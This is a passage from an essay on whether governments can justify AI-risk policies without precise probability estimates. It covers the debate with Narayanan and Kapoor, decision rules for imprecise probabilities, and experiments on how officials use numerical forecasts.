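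Shulman and Thornley's partial answer is that the exact risk often doesn't matter as long as it exceeds some low value. But an advocate of the $100 billion policy still has to explain why its effect is above 0.003 points and not a tenth of that. The other terms in the calculation are uncertain too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor note that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits a country loses by restricting AI, or quantify the harm of limiting people's freedom for reasons they can reasonably reject. A policy might even increase the risk.

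They prefer policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, such as whistleblower protection, mandatory reporting of AI accidents, early warning systems and research on how criminals actually use AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds security testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening makes it harder to build a biological weapon whether or not the attacker uses AI. RAND, a US research organisation, similarly describes resilience to AI risks as a hedge against several uncertainties at once.

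Their recommendation that governments promote competition and open AI models does not meet this standard. They admit that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. They are betting that such an AI is unlikely, or at least that there will be time to react, and people who disagree can reasonably ask them to justify this.

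### Replies

A product manager at Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that everyone forecasts AI risk, including people who call it "negligible". Numbers make those forecasts clear enough to compare and revise. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators confidently contradicted one another. Metaculus users' combined forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion.

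This one successful forecast doesn't show that anybody can justify a probability for extinction. It concerns a war, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for that kind of event. Wars have precedents, and forecasters could watch the troops gather before this one.

The reply also gives an imaginary example that shows, partly unintentionally, how numbers can expose a contradiction. One person puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would be "worrying", nobody could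 have found the contradiction.

Several readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can call it low either, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess. One reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. A package of inexpensive measures could be helpful if the risk is negligible and still be far too weak if it is high.

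Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with advocates who cite high risk estimates, because they use those estimates to support limits on freedom. This is a principle about what governments may do to people. It can justify refusing to restrict AI when the evidence is poor, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small. It is also a weak objection to measures that restrict nobody, such as funding research.

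### Whether restrictions lower the risk or raise it

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk". This is also a forecast of a policy's effect, and it needs as much support as the opposite forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that if only a few companies may build advanced models, many applications will depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will affect every application that uses it. They add that fewer outside researchers will be able to study the models for dangers, and that people may neglect other defences and be unprepared when somebody leaks a model or learns to build one cheaply.

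The likelihood of such a breakdown depends partly on how long restrictions can work. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model gets more expensive over time, but matching any given level of performance gets much cheaper. Restrictions meant to keep a particular ability out of circulation therefore fail within a few years. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay at a few months at most, because open models follow closely behind the best closed ones. They accept that a short delay can help if defenders use it to prepare. So whether restrictions help or hurt may depend on what else the government does during the delay.

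These arguments mostly concern people who misuse AI. Supporters of restrictions often worry more about AI systems escaping human control, in which case even a short delay might give researchers time to make the systems safe. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that developers can keep AI safe through control alone, without making sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restrictions might help contain a superintelligence while making other dangers worse.

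Suppose a restriction cuts the risk that AI escapes control by a tenth but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse by a tenth. Two people can agree on both effects and still disagree about whether the restriction helps, if they disagree about which risk is larger.

| Risk that AI escapes control | Risk of catastrophic misuse | Effect of the restriction on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Falls by 0.4 points |
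| 1% | 1% | No change |
| 0.1% | 1% | Rises by 0.09 points |

To know the direction, a government only needs to judge which of the two risks is larger, which is much easier than estimating the exact size of either. But it still has to make a judgment about probabilities, even if it refuses to use numbers.

How sure the government must be that a policy helps depends on the size of the possible effect. If the $100 billion policy would move the risk by 0.01 points one way or the other, the government must be about 65% sure that it helps. If the policy would move the risk by a full point, anything over 50.2% is enough. Taken literally, a cost-benefit test would let a government restrict a whole industry when it is barely more than 50% sure that the restriction helps. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification is most persuasive in a case like this, where the expected benefit is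 large only because the stakes are high.

### What can replace a single number

An adviser who can't defend a precise estimate can often report something vaguer that still settles the decision.

| What the adviser reports | What it can settle | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A range, such as 0.01 to 1 point | Whether to adopt the policy, if the whole range is above or below break-even | A clear answer when the range includes the break-even effect |
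| An order of magnitude, such as "hundredths of a point" | Often the same question, with less work | The choice between two policies of similar size |
| A ranking | Which of several equally expensive policies to fund first | Whether any of them is worth the money |

The decision is difficult when the range of possible effects includes the break-even point. Suppose the $100 billion policy could have any effect between raising the risk by 0.001 points and cutting it by 0.05. Its net value would then be between a loss of $134 billion and a gain of $1.6 trillion. Someone who refuses to say which values in the range are more likely has an imprecise probability and can't calculate an average. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases.

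A cautious government might choose the option with the least bad worst result. Adopting the policy could lose $134 billion and rejecting it changes nothing, so the government would reject it, giving up the chance of a large gain to avoid a much smaller loss. But the choice also depends on whether the government compares changes from the status quo or total losses. Suppose the policy helps if the baseline risk is 10% and does harm if it is 0.1%. If the government compares total losses, the worst result is a 10% baseline risk without the policy, so the same rule would lead it to adopt the policy.

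The government could instead minimise its greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between what it gets and what the best choice would have given it. Its greatest possible regret is $134 billion if it adopts the policy and $1.6 trillion if it rejects it, so this rule favours adopting it. The rule ignores how plausible the extremes are, so an advocate can change the result by raising the top of the range. Adding a third option can also reverse how the rule ranks the first two.

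A more permissive rule allows any choice that would be best for at least one value in the range. Here it allows both choices. This avoids overstating the evidence, but the decision must then be made some other way, such as by a vote. A government could also start an expensive programme one year and cancel it the next without breaking the rule.

All of these rules still require judgment about numbers, because somebody has to choose the ends of the range. But the ends seldom need to be exact. In this example, minimising regret favours the policy as long as the top of the range is above about 0.007 points, so it doesn't matter whether the true top is 0.05 or 0.5.

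### How officials respond to numbers

Critics of numerical forecasts often warn that decision-makers will mistake a guess for a scientific result and act too boldly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials, mostly senior US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local forces. In the rescue scenario, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a compound, and others that there was a 65% chance. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

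Average support for acting was lower with numbers than with words in all three groups. The difference was 0.45 points among the online participants. Among 208 of the officials it was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The other 199 officials saw only a version of the hostage rescue. Their support for acting was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words, and their support for waiting was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words.

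These results count against the warning, but they don't show that numbers improve decisions, because nobody knows whether the extra caution was wise. The experiment also used large probabilities, such as 50%, 65% and 80%, and officials might treat a tenth of a percentage point differently. With AI, caution could mean adopting a safety rule early or waiting for better evidence first.

People had more trouble with numbers when they had to produce them. In a second experiment, participants judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". The researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same coarse scale before scoring them. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap among online participants was 11%. Other ways of translating the words reduced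 the gap to between 4% and 8%. People who gave percentages chose extreme values more often, and the least accurate participants accounted for most of the difference. Among participants with better than median scores, the format made no significant difference.

Expressing probabilities in words doesn't prevent overconfidence, though. Friedman later collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials from more than forty countries for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Some officials first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was better than that of the others (0.274 compared with 0.291), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. Both scores are still worse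 than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% every time.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. Asking officials only whether an AI restriction would lower the risk could therefore exaggerate their confidence that it would. A survey could ask half of them for the chance that the restriction lowers the risk, and the other half for the chance that it doesn't.
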